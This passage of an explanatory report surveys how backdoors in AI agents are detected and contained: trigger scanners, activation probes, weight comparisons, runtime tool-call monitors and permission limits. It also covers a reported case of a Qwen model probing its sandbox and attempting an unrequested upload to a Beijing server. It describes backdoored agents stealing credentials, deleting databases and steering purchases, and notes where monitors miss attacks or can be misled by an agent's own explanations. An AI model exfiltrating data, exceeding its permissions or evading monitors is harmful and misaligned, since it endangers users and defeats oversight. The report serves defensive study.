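The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often sets off the payload. In some models a single token is enough.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some that had learned the backdoor through LoRA. The scanner requires no knowledge of the payload and no further training of the model. AI News reported that it raised no false alarms on 13 benign models and found working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write vulnerable code. But 13 models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still pass all 13 about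 5% of the time.

Microsoft says the method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response. Payloads that vary, such as insecure code tailored to each program, are harder for it to handle. AI News adds that the method focuses on fixed triggers and that attackers might develop triggers that depend on context. A trigger that is a topic, such as headphones, has no single wording to recover, and one that is a sequence of events may not appear as one piece of text.

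Microsoft's published account covers text and code but not tool calls. The scanner might work fairly well on SilentCall, whose upload command is fixed, but the command appears next to a legitimate call that changes with each request, so the model's full output would still vary. The scanner seems likely to work less well on Lazarus, because the model has no poisoned training examples to memorise.

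### Probing internal activations

A probe is a simple formula that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works, to estimate what the model is about to do. A linear probe calculates a score

$$s = w \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the model's activations and $w$ is a direction that the researchers have chosen.

Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024). To find a direction for each probe, the team compared the model's activations for opposite answers to simple questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The team did not use the trigger to build the probes, but the best ones almost perfectly separated cases in which a model was about to misbehave from those in which it was not.

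The probe scores one input at a time, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger can find the backdoor only by happening to supply it. Otherwise the backdoor stays inactive and the probe has nothing unusual to measure. Before release, the method therefore has the same difficulty as random testing, and it is better suited to monitoring an agent in use.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to use the same kind of direction to switch backdoors off. They took 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters and added a fixed push to the activations:

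$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than a random one. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender should check those too.

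Neither study planted backdoors in agents that call tools. The closest evidence on agents is a 2024 test of the DAN detector on shopping agents, in which it missed almost every poisoned case. But DAN flags activations that are far from their normal range, while Anthropic's probes measure activations along a chosen direction, so we can't tell from that test how well the probes would work on agents.

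### Comparing a model with the original

A developer who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspicious one:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}}.$$

If the two models should be identical, any difference is a reason to reject the suspicious copy. The developer can check for a difference without examining the weights by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files. A file's checksum would almost certainly change if anyone had altered the file.

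The comparison is harder when someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft says that legitimate fine-tuning spreads changes across the weights, while planted neurons usually appear as large changes to a few weight vectors. A Lazarus edit to one of the test models changed only seven of more than 12,000 neurons in a single block, so it should be noticeable when compared with the original model or a normal fine-tune.

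Lazarus can also leave signs in the edited model that are detectable without the original for comparison. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can identify the unusual edits. Zeng and colleagues had agents build detectors that did not use the original weights. These detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others.

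Those error rates would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 uploaded models have a Lazarus backdoor. The detectors would catch about nine but also flag about 970 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have the backdoor. Staff could use the results to choose models for closer inspection, but not to ban them automatically. This is one reason Microsoft's researchers say that reliable detection needs the original weights.

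Backdoors that come from fine-tuning are harder to notice, because the poisoned and clean examples change the weights together. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that LoRA can change the weights in only a limited number of directions, while full fine-tuning can spread its changes over many. A test designed for one method may therefore not work well on the other.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the models' activations instead of the size of the weight changes. It measures how far a LoRA add-on moves the refusal direction, the direction in the original model's activations associated with refusing a request. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, five add-ons with backdoors moved this direction much further than one clean add-on did. The defender needs the original model but doesn't need to know the trigger.

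*LoRA-Patch*'s comparison included only one clean add-on, so it is hard to say how much movement in the refusal direction is normal. The comparison also did not involve tool calls. The signal may depend on the payload too. A backdoor that makes an agent secretly favour one brand need not change how the agent refuses requests, so the refusal direction might look normal.

### Comparing a model with a benign twin

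Pallakonda and colleagues proposed a different comparison for fine-tuned models, between the suspicious model and a benign twin. The defender trains the twin from the same original model, using the same recipe but only clean data. If the suspicious model has moved further from the original than the twin has, the extra movement may come from poisoned data.

To measure movement, they compared how the values in each group of weights were distributed before and after training. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

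$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(x) - F_{\text{original}}(x) \right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of weights with a value of $x$ or less. The statistic is zero if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table gives the largest value found in any group of weights.

| Model size | Benign twin | SilentCall model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.2 |
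| 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.5 |

At both model sizes, the backdoored model moved further than its benign twin, even after the same number of training steps. But the larger benign twin moved about four times as far as the smaller backdoored model, so no fixed limit on movement could separate clean models from backdoored ones here. The defender therefore needs a benign twin to compare with each suspicious model.

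On 500 ordinary prompts, the backdoored model's activations had moved 1.2 times as far as the twin's at the larger model size, but only 1.04 times as far at the smaller. The weights gave a clearer signal than the activations, although the backdoor was present in both.

The audit does not require the defender to know the trigger or the payload, but it does require detailed knowledge of how the model was trained. In this experiment, the twin trained on the same conversations as the backdoored model, without the poisoned copies. An honest publisher might share such data, but a malicious one could describe it falsely. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how closely the twin's training must match the backdoored model's. Some of the gap might also come from differences between benign training runs, and one twin per model size is too few to measure that.

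They think model hosting sites and safety teams could run the audit, but ordinary users could not. Even a hosting site would have to train another model for each one it checked, which could be expensive for large models.

### A detector that flagged almost everything

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) also starts by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, but does not need a twin. It breaks the difference into separate directions using singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra:

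$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is one direction of change, and $\sigma_i$ measures its size. The largest terms show what fine-tuning changed most. The detector runs the model on clean tasks and records how strongly its activations align with these directions. It then flags any later task whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. The idea is that a trigger will activate a change that clean tasks do not.

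Boisvert and colleagues tried this detector on their backdoored agents after clean fine-tuning. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of the benign customer-service tasks and 100% of the benign web tasks. Its perfect detection rate is therefore useless on the web tasks, where it could not distinguish an attack from a normal purchase.

The examples of normal behaviour were probably at fault. For the customer-service agent, the researchers used 1,000 examples from the clean training data, but most were general tool calls rather than airline conversations, so real airline tasks looked abnormal. For the web agent, they used 10,000 traces from another collection on the same simulated websites, and even these were not similar enough.

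Better examples might improve the results, but a company has to choose them before it knows everything its customers will ask. New customers and new tools would also change what normal work looks like. The detector can work without information about the trigger or payload, but it needs a very good picture of the agent's ordinary work. Like a probe, it checks one task at a time, so it cannot clear a model before release, because a backdoor could go unnoticed unless a tester happened to supply the trigger.

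### Why provenance matters

Most of the stronger tests depend on provenance, a reliable record of where a model came from and who has changed it since. Without that record, a developer may compare a suspect model with the wrong original or train a misleading twin. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

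Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared original before deployment and again after each update. The repeat checks matter because an intruder could alter a model that had already passed inspection. A company also needs to protect its copy of the original, since someone who could replace both files could hide the change.

The origins of models on public sites are often poorly documented. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody altered them so that they no longer refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them. Comparing any of these models with its original would reveal changes, and the developer would have to work out whether removing refusals explained all of them.

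An AgentQ backdoor appears only after the model is compressed, so a behavioural test of the uncompressed model would miss it. Developers should test the compressed version they plan to run, and record who compressed it and from which file.

Good records cannot help if the original model already has a backdoor. A checksum would confirm that the developer received exactly what a malicious publisher released, and subtracting the publisher's weights from an unchanged copy would give zero everywhere. Both checks would give the same results if an honest publisher had unknowingly trained the backdoor into the model by using poisoned web pages.

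## What can be caught while the agent is running?

A backdoored model may pass every test before release, but it can't steal a password until it writes a tool call and the surrounding software runs it. The software can hold each call while a monitor checks what the agent is about to do. This check doesn't require anyone to know the trigger or even suspect the model. Pallakonda and colleagues think this favours the defender, because monitoring an agent, like poisoning one, takes few resources.

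The check has to come before the call runs, because nobody can take back a stolen password.

### A fast filter and a slower judge

Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor and tested it on SilentCall's credential upload. First, a small classifier looks only at the call and takes about 4 milliseconds to label it safe, warning or critical. Critical calls then go to a language-model judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call.

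The monitor checked 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were malicious. The false-positive rate here is the share of legitimate calls that the monitor flags.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False-positive rate | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
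| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier alone wrongly flagged 1,116 of the 6,826 legitimate calls. Some were harmless diagnostic commands, while others, such as scheduling a recurring job, look like an attack unless one knows what the user asked for. The recommended judge, Qwen3.5-2B, cleared about nine in ten of these false alarms.

If the classifier flags a share $f_1$ of legitimate calls and the judge upholds a share $f_2$ of those flags, the combined false-positive rate is

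$$f = f_1 \times f_2 \approx 0.1635 \times 0.106 \approx 0.0173.$$

Detection rates multiply in the same way, so a judge can remove the classifier's false alarms but can't catch attacks the classifier missed. It can also dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. The smallest judge did this twice, both times when the user was asking about cloud-storage credentials and the theft looked like part of the task.

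The delays in the table are probably longer than they would be in normal use. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, so the judge had to read 43% of all test calls. In ordinary traffic it would read about 16%, and the average delay with Qwen3.5-2B would be nearer 200 milliseconds.

All 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor recognises one upload command whatever conversation surrounds it. The test does not measure how many other payloads it would recognise. It is encouraging that the classifier caught the command without having seen it in training, but sending credentials to an unknown address is among the most obvious kinds of malicious tool call.

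The judge's settings also affect its accuracy. In an earlier run with more random sampling, detection fell to 73% and the false-positive rate rose to 29%. The judge's explanations are also poor evidence. In one case it correctly blocked a call, but its explanation cited a destination that was not in the call.

### The same call in two settings

Boisvert and colleagues used three GPT-5 models as judges of their own backdoored agents, with very uneven results.

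| Judge | Web tasks: attacks caught | Web tasks: false positives | Customer service: attacks caught | Customer service: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 87.5% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

GPT-5 mini was perfect on web tasks, but in customer service it missed every attack and flagged most of the legitimate work. The full GPT-5 caught the fewest attacks on the web, so a larger judge is not necessarily better. The customer-service test had only 25 tasks, each run three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even the lowest false-positive rate in that test, 34%, would make a monitor unusable.

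The difference probably comes from what each agent normally does. A web agent mostly clicks and types, and the researchers had to add the ability to send data to an outside address, so any use of it stood out. A customer-service agent handles names, addresses and payment details all day. The same call could book a courier the customer asked for or leak the address of someone who only wanted a different shirt size, and the judge has to read the conversation to tell the two apart.

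Showing the judge everything can make it less effective, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check for the company's coding agent in which the judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic withholds the explanations because the agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad call, and the output because a web page could contain instructions aimed at the judge. When Anthropic included this text, the judge was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

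The second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, but it also raised the share of synthetic data thefts that the system missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. The system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic designed the check mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes and did not test it on backdoors, although the data thefts resemble SilentCall's payload. A later version missed 7% of attacks that outside testers had designed to defeat it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

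### Checking the agent against its own reasoning

Li and colleagues take the opposite approach to the agent's explanations and make them the main evidence. Their method, ReAgent, looks for two kinds of inconsistency. At each step $i$, it compares the agent's thought $T_i$ with its action $A_i$. After the task, it has the model reconstruct the user's instruction from the thoughts alone, and compares this reconstruction $I'$ with the real instruction $I$. It raises an alarm if

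$$\kappa_{\text{exec}}(T_i, A_i) = 0 \text{ for some } i, \quad \text{or} \quad \kappa_{\text{plan}}(I, I') = 0,$$

where each $\kappa$ is 1 if the two texts agree and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the word "error" in a file, and a backdoor makes it delete the folder instead. If the agent's thought mentions only searching, the deletion contradicts it and the first check flags the mismatch. If the thought mentions deleting, the reconstructed instruction will too, and the second check flags that it differs from the user's request. An attacker who avoids one check therefore makes the other more likely to detect the attack.

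The results below come from agents with half of their training data poisoned. "Missed" is the share of attacks that got past both checks.

| Task | Where the payload shows | GPT-3.5: missed | GPT-3.5: false positives | Llama 3 8B: missed | Llama 3 8B: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Thought and action | 4% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Database | Action only | 2% | 10% | 33% | 8% |
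| Files | Thought and action | 24% | 5% | 28% | 4% |
| Files | Action only | 44% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Shopping | Thought and action | 12% | 17% | 37% | 16% |
| Shopping | Action only | 10% | 12% | 48% | 22% |

ReAgent worked best on the database, where the payload deleted rows that the user had asked only to update. It did worst on the Llama 3 shopping agent, where the backdoor made the agent buy one brand of sneakers. Li and colleagues explain that such a purchase fits the user's request, so ReAgent may find no contradiction. It is most likely to catch the purchase when the agent's thoughts name a brand that the user never mentioned.

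Harmless differences in wording also caused false positives. For example, the model sometimes treated "below $40.00" in the user's request and "within my price range" in the reconstruction as different instructions. In one comparison, having the model explain its verdict cut false positives from 38% to 6%.

ReAgent compares instructions only after the task is over, so this check can reveal a deleted table but can't prevent the deletion. ReAgent also relies on the backdoored agent to judge itself. Li and colleagues assume that the attack has left the agent's judgement intact, but an attacker who controls the training might damage that too. The models tested are old, though the method still missed 12% of attacks on the file tasks with the newer GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues describe defences designed for backdoored agents as scarce, and list ReAgent among them.

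A monitor can also read the model's internal states as it runs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one that replaces the model's output with a safe fallback when those states look abnormal. A company that hosts the model could use this, but a customer who can see only its output could not.

### Harm spread over several steps

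A robot can do harm through a series of actions that are harmless on their own. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, gives the example of a robot that puts someone's medication in a cardboard box and later throws the box away, which would be fine if the box were empty. The example comes from researchers at Binghamton University, who had also backdoored a robot's planner so that a trigger made the robot perform a cutting motion on a model hand instead of a plastic apple.

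The defence in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. It first filters out objects that the plan doesn't involve. A trusted language model then judges the plan one step at a time, using a record of where everything is and what has happened so far. If a step passes, a second call to the model updates the record. When the model judges the step where the robot reaches for the box, the record therefore shows that the medication is inside.

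Checking plans step by step helped the weaker judges. Microsoft's Phi-4 model found only 51% of the harmful plans when it read each plan all at once, and checking step by step raised that share substantially. But it also made stronger judges flag more harmless plans. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 96% to 75%, while the share of harmful plans it found stayed at about 86%. Some judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin or throwing out clean towels.

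Altaweel and colleagues created the harmful plans by inserting dangerous steps into harmless plans from a household simulator. The results therefore measure how well a judge spots these inserted steps, and a backdoored planner might produce dangerous steps that are harder to spot.

### Ten bad calls in a million

Researchers usually test monitors on data with plenty of attacks in it. In real use almost every call is legitimate, which makes even a low false-positive rate a problem. Suppose a company's agents make a million legitimate calls and ten malicious ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.73%, the monitor raises

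$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0173 = 17{,}300$$

false alarms. Even if it catches all ten attacks, only one alarm in 1,731 is real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of calls is malicious, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of these and flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

The next table applies this to the monitors above, on the generous assumption that their published rates would hold for this company.

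| Monitor | False alarms | Attacks caught, of 10 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentCall classifier alone | 163,500 | 10 | 0.006% |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 17,300 | 10 | 0.06% |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 6,700 | 10 | 0.15% |
| Anthropic's two-stage check | 4,000 | About 9 | 0.2% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%, which is 400 times lower than the best rate in the table.

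How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each of the 17,300 alarms, the work takes about 577 hours, and the reviewer will soon expect every alarm to be false. An automatic block takes far less work. In Anthropic's system, the agent is told of the refusal and instructed to find a safer way, and it usually finds one. The system stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and hands over to a person if one is available.

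Automatic blocking may prevent a theft without anyone learning that the model has a backdoor, since ten correct blocks look much like the thousands of mistaken ones. The agent then stays in use and tries again whenever its trigger appears. If a monitor misses 5.7% of thefts and its misses are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds ($1 - 0.943^{10} \approx 0.44$). Grouping the blocked calls by destination might expose the pattern, because ten attempts to reach the same unknown server are more suspicious than one.

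### Harm hidden inside a tool

A monitor that reads tool calls can also approve a call that does something its name doesn't suggest. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested a tool described as a software patch checker. It checked the patch but also deleted a system file, and neither the call nor its output showed the deletion.

AgentBouncer therefore checks network requests and system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start another program. A language model judges whether each request is safe and necessary for the task, and a refused request never takes effect. An existing defence watched for the same events but killed the offending program only after the file was gone.

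Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer, a runtime defence, against 340 attacks on software-engineering agents. The attacks used injected instructions, malicious tools and poisoned code. AgentBouncer cut their success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%, but caused 0.25% of benign tool calls to fail. It added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to the average task.

The method assumes that the agent's own model is not malicious. It should still offer some protection against a backdoored model, which would need system calls to delete a file. However, the judge reads the agent's stated reason for each tool call, and a backdoored model could give a misleading one. Anthropic's judge avoids this risk because it never sees the agent's reasons.

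### Limiting the damage without detecting anything

An operator can also limit in advance what the agent can do, which reduces the harm even if nobody notices the backdoor. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on adopting agents. According to GovConExec, the guidance recommends giving an agent the least access it needs, layering security measures, monitoring continuously and keeping people in charge of high-impact actions.

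Restricting an agent's permissions can stop attacks that a monitor would find hard to recognise. Pallakonda and colleagues note that two guardrail products failed to stop the disguised leaks from Zhang and Pei's agents. Removing either the agents' access to stored personal data or their ability to contact arbitrary servers would have prevented the leaks.

| Measure | Upload to an unknown server | Deletion of a database | Purchase of a favoured brand |
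|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the database | No effect | Prevents it | No effect |
| Network access to approved addresses only | Prevents it | No effect | No effect if the shop is approved |
| Running the agent in isolation, on a copy of the data | No effect if it can still reach the internet | Damages only the copy | No effect |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Helps if the person notices | Helps if the person notices | Unlikely to help |

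These limits can make an agent less useful, and they take work to set up. An agent that can only read a database can't update a customer's order. *MalTool* (2026) points out that suitable rules for a given task are hard to write, because loose rules leave the agent exposed and strict ones stop useful tools from working. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious, since somebody has to configure each new capability and some jobs need network access.

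Human approval is a weak safeguard when people have to review many requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful with their own files than they were in the test environment.

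People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so it makes sense to save human approval for actions such as transferring money or changing a live database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. However, a reviewer who sees only these actions would miss a backdoor that makes many small purchases.

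None of these limits prevents a biased choice among permitted options. A shopping agent must be able to buy headphones, so the operator can't remove that permission. The shop is an approved address and the user asked for the purchase, so a judge would have good reason to call it warranted. Joos and Pradel explicitly exclude actions that are merely worse than they should be, such as a poor change to a program. The limits also don't stop an agent from always sending its text to the same one of three approved translation services.

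An operator might notice such a bias by comparing many orders, but would need to know what a clean agent would have bought. If a brand makes a quarter of the suitable headphones, an agent choosing among them at random would pick that brand ten times in a row about once in a million tries ($0.25^{10}$). A good agent doesn't choose at random, though, and might pick the same brand every time because its headphones are the best value.

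## Have backdoors been found in agents that people use?

In all the experiments described above, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the trigger and the payload in advance. These experiments show that such attacks can work, but not whether a criminal or a government has ever used one. Evidence of real use would have to come from investigating a model that people had already downloaded.

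Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its neuron-editing method, when it published the method in November 2026. This is little evidence about whether attackers have used other methods, such as fine-tuning a model on poisoned examples, which researchers had described years earlier.

About two weeks before Microsoft's announcement, a widely used model had done something that looked very much like a backdoor at work.

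### The upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download its weights. It had been public since August, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, puts its downloads at more than three million.

Cohere was running the model on a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then used several. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the machine's network settings. It then tried to upload a test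 string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the outside. The string was only a short placeholder, so a successful upload would have leaked nothing valuable. Cohere was concerned that the same request from a developer's laptop would have reached the server before anyone noticed.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could still produce up to 100 such calls in that time.

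AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours. According to Cornelißen, the company had still not commented by 27 October, or answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) relays TechCrunch's observation that Cohere sells its own models to governments and would benefit if officials became warier of free Chinese ones. But Cohere released its raw records and a script so that others could check its account.

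### Replaying the moment

Cohere looked for a trigger by writing the beginning of a network command and having the model finish it hundreds of times, a technique called prefilling. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

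Critics objected that prefilling steers a model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. A command to save a download needs an address, so the jump to 92% is not very surprising. Most of the increase in watchlist hosts comes from the model writing more addresses. If both figures are shares of all completions, the proportion of addresses on the watchlist only doubled, from about 12% ($0.5/4$) to 25% ($23/92$), while the raw figure rose 46-fold.

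In some of the prefilled tests, the model tried to reach an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys in 23% to 36% of completions. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox contained none.

Three days after Cohere's report, the security company Check Point published its own test in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Check Point sells security products, including some for AI agents, so it could also benefit if companies are worried. Its researchers took the recorded upload command, cut it off just before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times.

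Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently local. No host can have appeared more than 13 times, since the other 51 each appeared at least once. A backdoor with a fixed destination, like the one in SilentCall, should have produced the same host almost every time.

The replays begin after the model has decided to upload something, so they can't show how often it makes that decision without being asked. Wes notes that Check Point acknowledges this. Check Point also found that swapping the order of two download programs in an earlier command changed how often the model then wrote a network command. Language models are often sensitive to such small changes in wording, and an investigator could easily mistake one for a trigger.

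Other teams found similar behaviour in related models. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found requests to an Alibaba proxy in its records from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 models. The security company Zenity found the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 command completions by Qwen3.8-27B, but in none of the completions by two Qwen3.6 models. Something in the training of the 3.8 generation probably caused the behaviour.

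An independent rerun produced no uploads in 170 attempts, which is weak reassurance. If each attempt had a one in 100,000 chance of producing an upload, the chance of at least one upload in 170 attempts would have been about 0.17%.

### An innocent explanation

Companies train agents on thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for completing each one. Syzov (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* ("Alibaba's Qwen AI model tried to send a file to Beijing from Canada"), explains that if Qwen's simulations regularly saved files on Alibaba's cloud servers, the model could have learned to put files there by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's models had also picked up strange habits in training simulators.

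Another experiment with Qwen3.8-27B fits this explanation. The researchers made a web page appear to be blocked, and in 74 of 512 runs the model responded by trying an Alibaba address that nobody had given it. In its reasoning it often planned to try a cache or a mirror, but it never mentioned Alibaba. All 74 addresses followed the same template, which the model had apparently memorised, and none contained any part of the page it was trying to read.

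### What would show that it was a backdoor?

Four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish a backdoor from a quirk. SilentCall is a clear case of a backdoor because the researchers planted it themselves.

| Evidence | SilentCall | Qwen incident |
|---|---|---|
| A condition reliably switches the behaviour on and off | Yes, the year | No |
| The payload serves someone | Yes, it steals credentials | Not shown |
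| The weights or training data show signs of planting | Yes, the researchers made the poisoned data | Signs of a learned habit, but not of planting |
| Ordinary error and prompt injection are ruled out | Yes, clean models never made the upload | No |

The behaviour did not recur when the original prompt was run again, which is fairly good evidence that the prompt contained no reliable trigger. Experimental backdoors in agents often work in more than 90% of triggered cases, so a similar one would probably have been set off again in the second run. The trigger may still have been somewhere else, or it may seldom work. A blocked web page is a better candidate for the trigger, but it led to the Alibaba address in only 14.5% of runs, and an agent without a backdoor would also look for another route around a blocked page.

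It is hard to see who would have gained from the upload. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the destination address did not exist, although somebody else could have claimed it. The model did check whether its upload had worked, which would fit a thief sending a harmless string first to test the connection. But the thief would need to own the destination, and Check Point's 52 hosts make a planned collection point less likely.

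In the blocked-page experiment, the researchers identified neurons that contributed to the behaviour. When they switched these off just as the model was writing the address, the requests fell from 14 in 128 runs to none. The weights therefore contain traces of the behaviour, but this doesn't show that someone planted it, because weights store everything a model learns, including its mistakes. Training examples that pair a particular condition with an upload might be evidence of planting. Alibaba could look for these, but Cohere says nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can settle whether the behaviour was intended.

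Ordinary error is still the leading explanation among the researchers TechCrunch cited. Prompt injection seems less likely because neither Constantin nor Bot Mutiny mentions a hidden instruction in the benchmark material, though neither describes a systematic search for one. According to Bot Mutiny, one initial sceptic who read Cohere's records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

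The incident therefore did not fully meet any of the four criteria. It was still a security problem, because an agent that uploads things without being asked is unsafe whatever the cause. Wes recommends not giving the model broad autonomy until someone has investigated further.

Another finding about Qwen comes closer to the first criterion. In October 2026, the company Hirundo reported that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder changed with the client named in the system prompt. This resembles the sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. But a model could also pick up associations with particular organisations from ordinary text, without anyone planning it. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team (*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*,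 2026). Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model, so it has an interest in the result too.

### Malicious files and add-ons

Attackers have targeted people who use AI models and agents, but often with ordinary malware. Some file formats for saving models can include code that runs when somebody loads the file, and security companies have found malicious files of this kind on public model sites. This code can take over a computer before the model produces any text. The model has not learned anything malicious, and the code would work just as well if the weights in the file were random numbers.

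Malware can also reach agents through their add-ons. AI CERTs reports that a Koi Security audit in early 2026 flagged 341 malicious "skills", which are add-ons for OpenClaw agents. In February 2026, an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which developers use to run a coding agent. The altered version's installation script silently installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 machines.

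These cases are easy to confuse with backdoors in a model, partly because security researchers use the same word for both, but the repairs differ. Deleting a malicious skill or reinstalling a clean version of the tool removes the attacker's code, and the owner can keep the same model. Neither step would remove a behaviour that the model had learned in training. A scanner that looks for malicious code in a model file would not flag a SilentCall model, because the backdoor can be in the weights alone.

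### Why a lack of confirmed cases would prove little

Even if nobody had ever confirmed a trigger-dependent backdoor in a released model, that would be weak evidence that none exist. If $n$ backdoored models are in use and each independently has a chance $c$ of being discovered and confirmed, the chance that none has been confirmed is

$$(1 - c)^n.$$

If there are five such models and each has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that none is discovered is about 77%. Someone who initially considered five backdoored models and none equally likely should then lower the probability of five only from 50% to about 44%. If each model had a 60% chance of being discovered, the same lack of discoveries would lower it to about 1%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how hard people have looked and how well their methods work.

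The value of $c$ is probably low, since ordinary tests can easily miss a dormant backdoor. Even when someone notices strange behaviour, as Cohere did, confirming a backdoor may require training records that only the suspected company has. A company that finds a backdoor in its own agent may also decide not to announce it.

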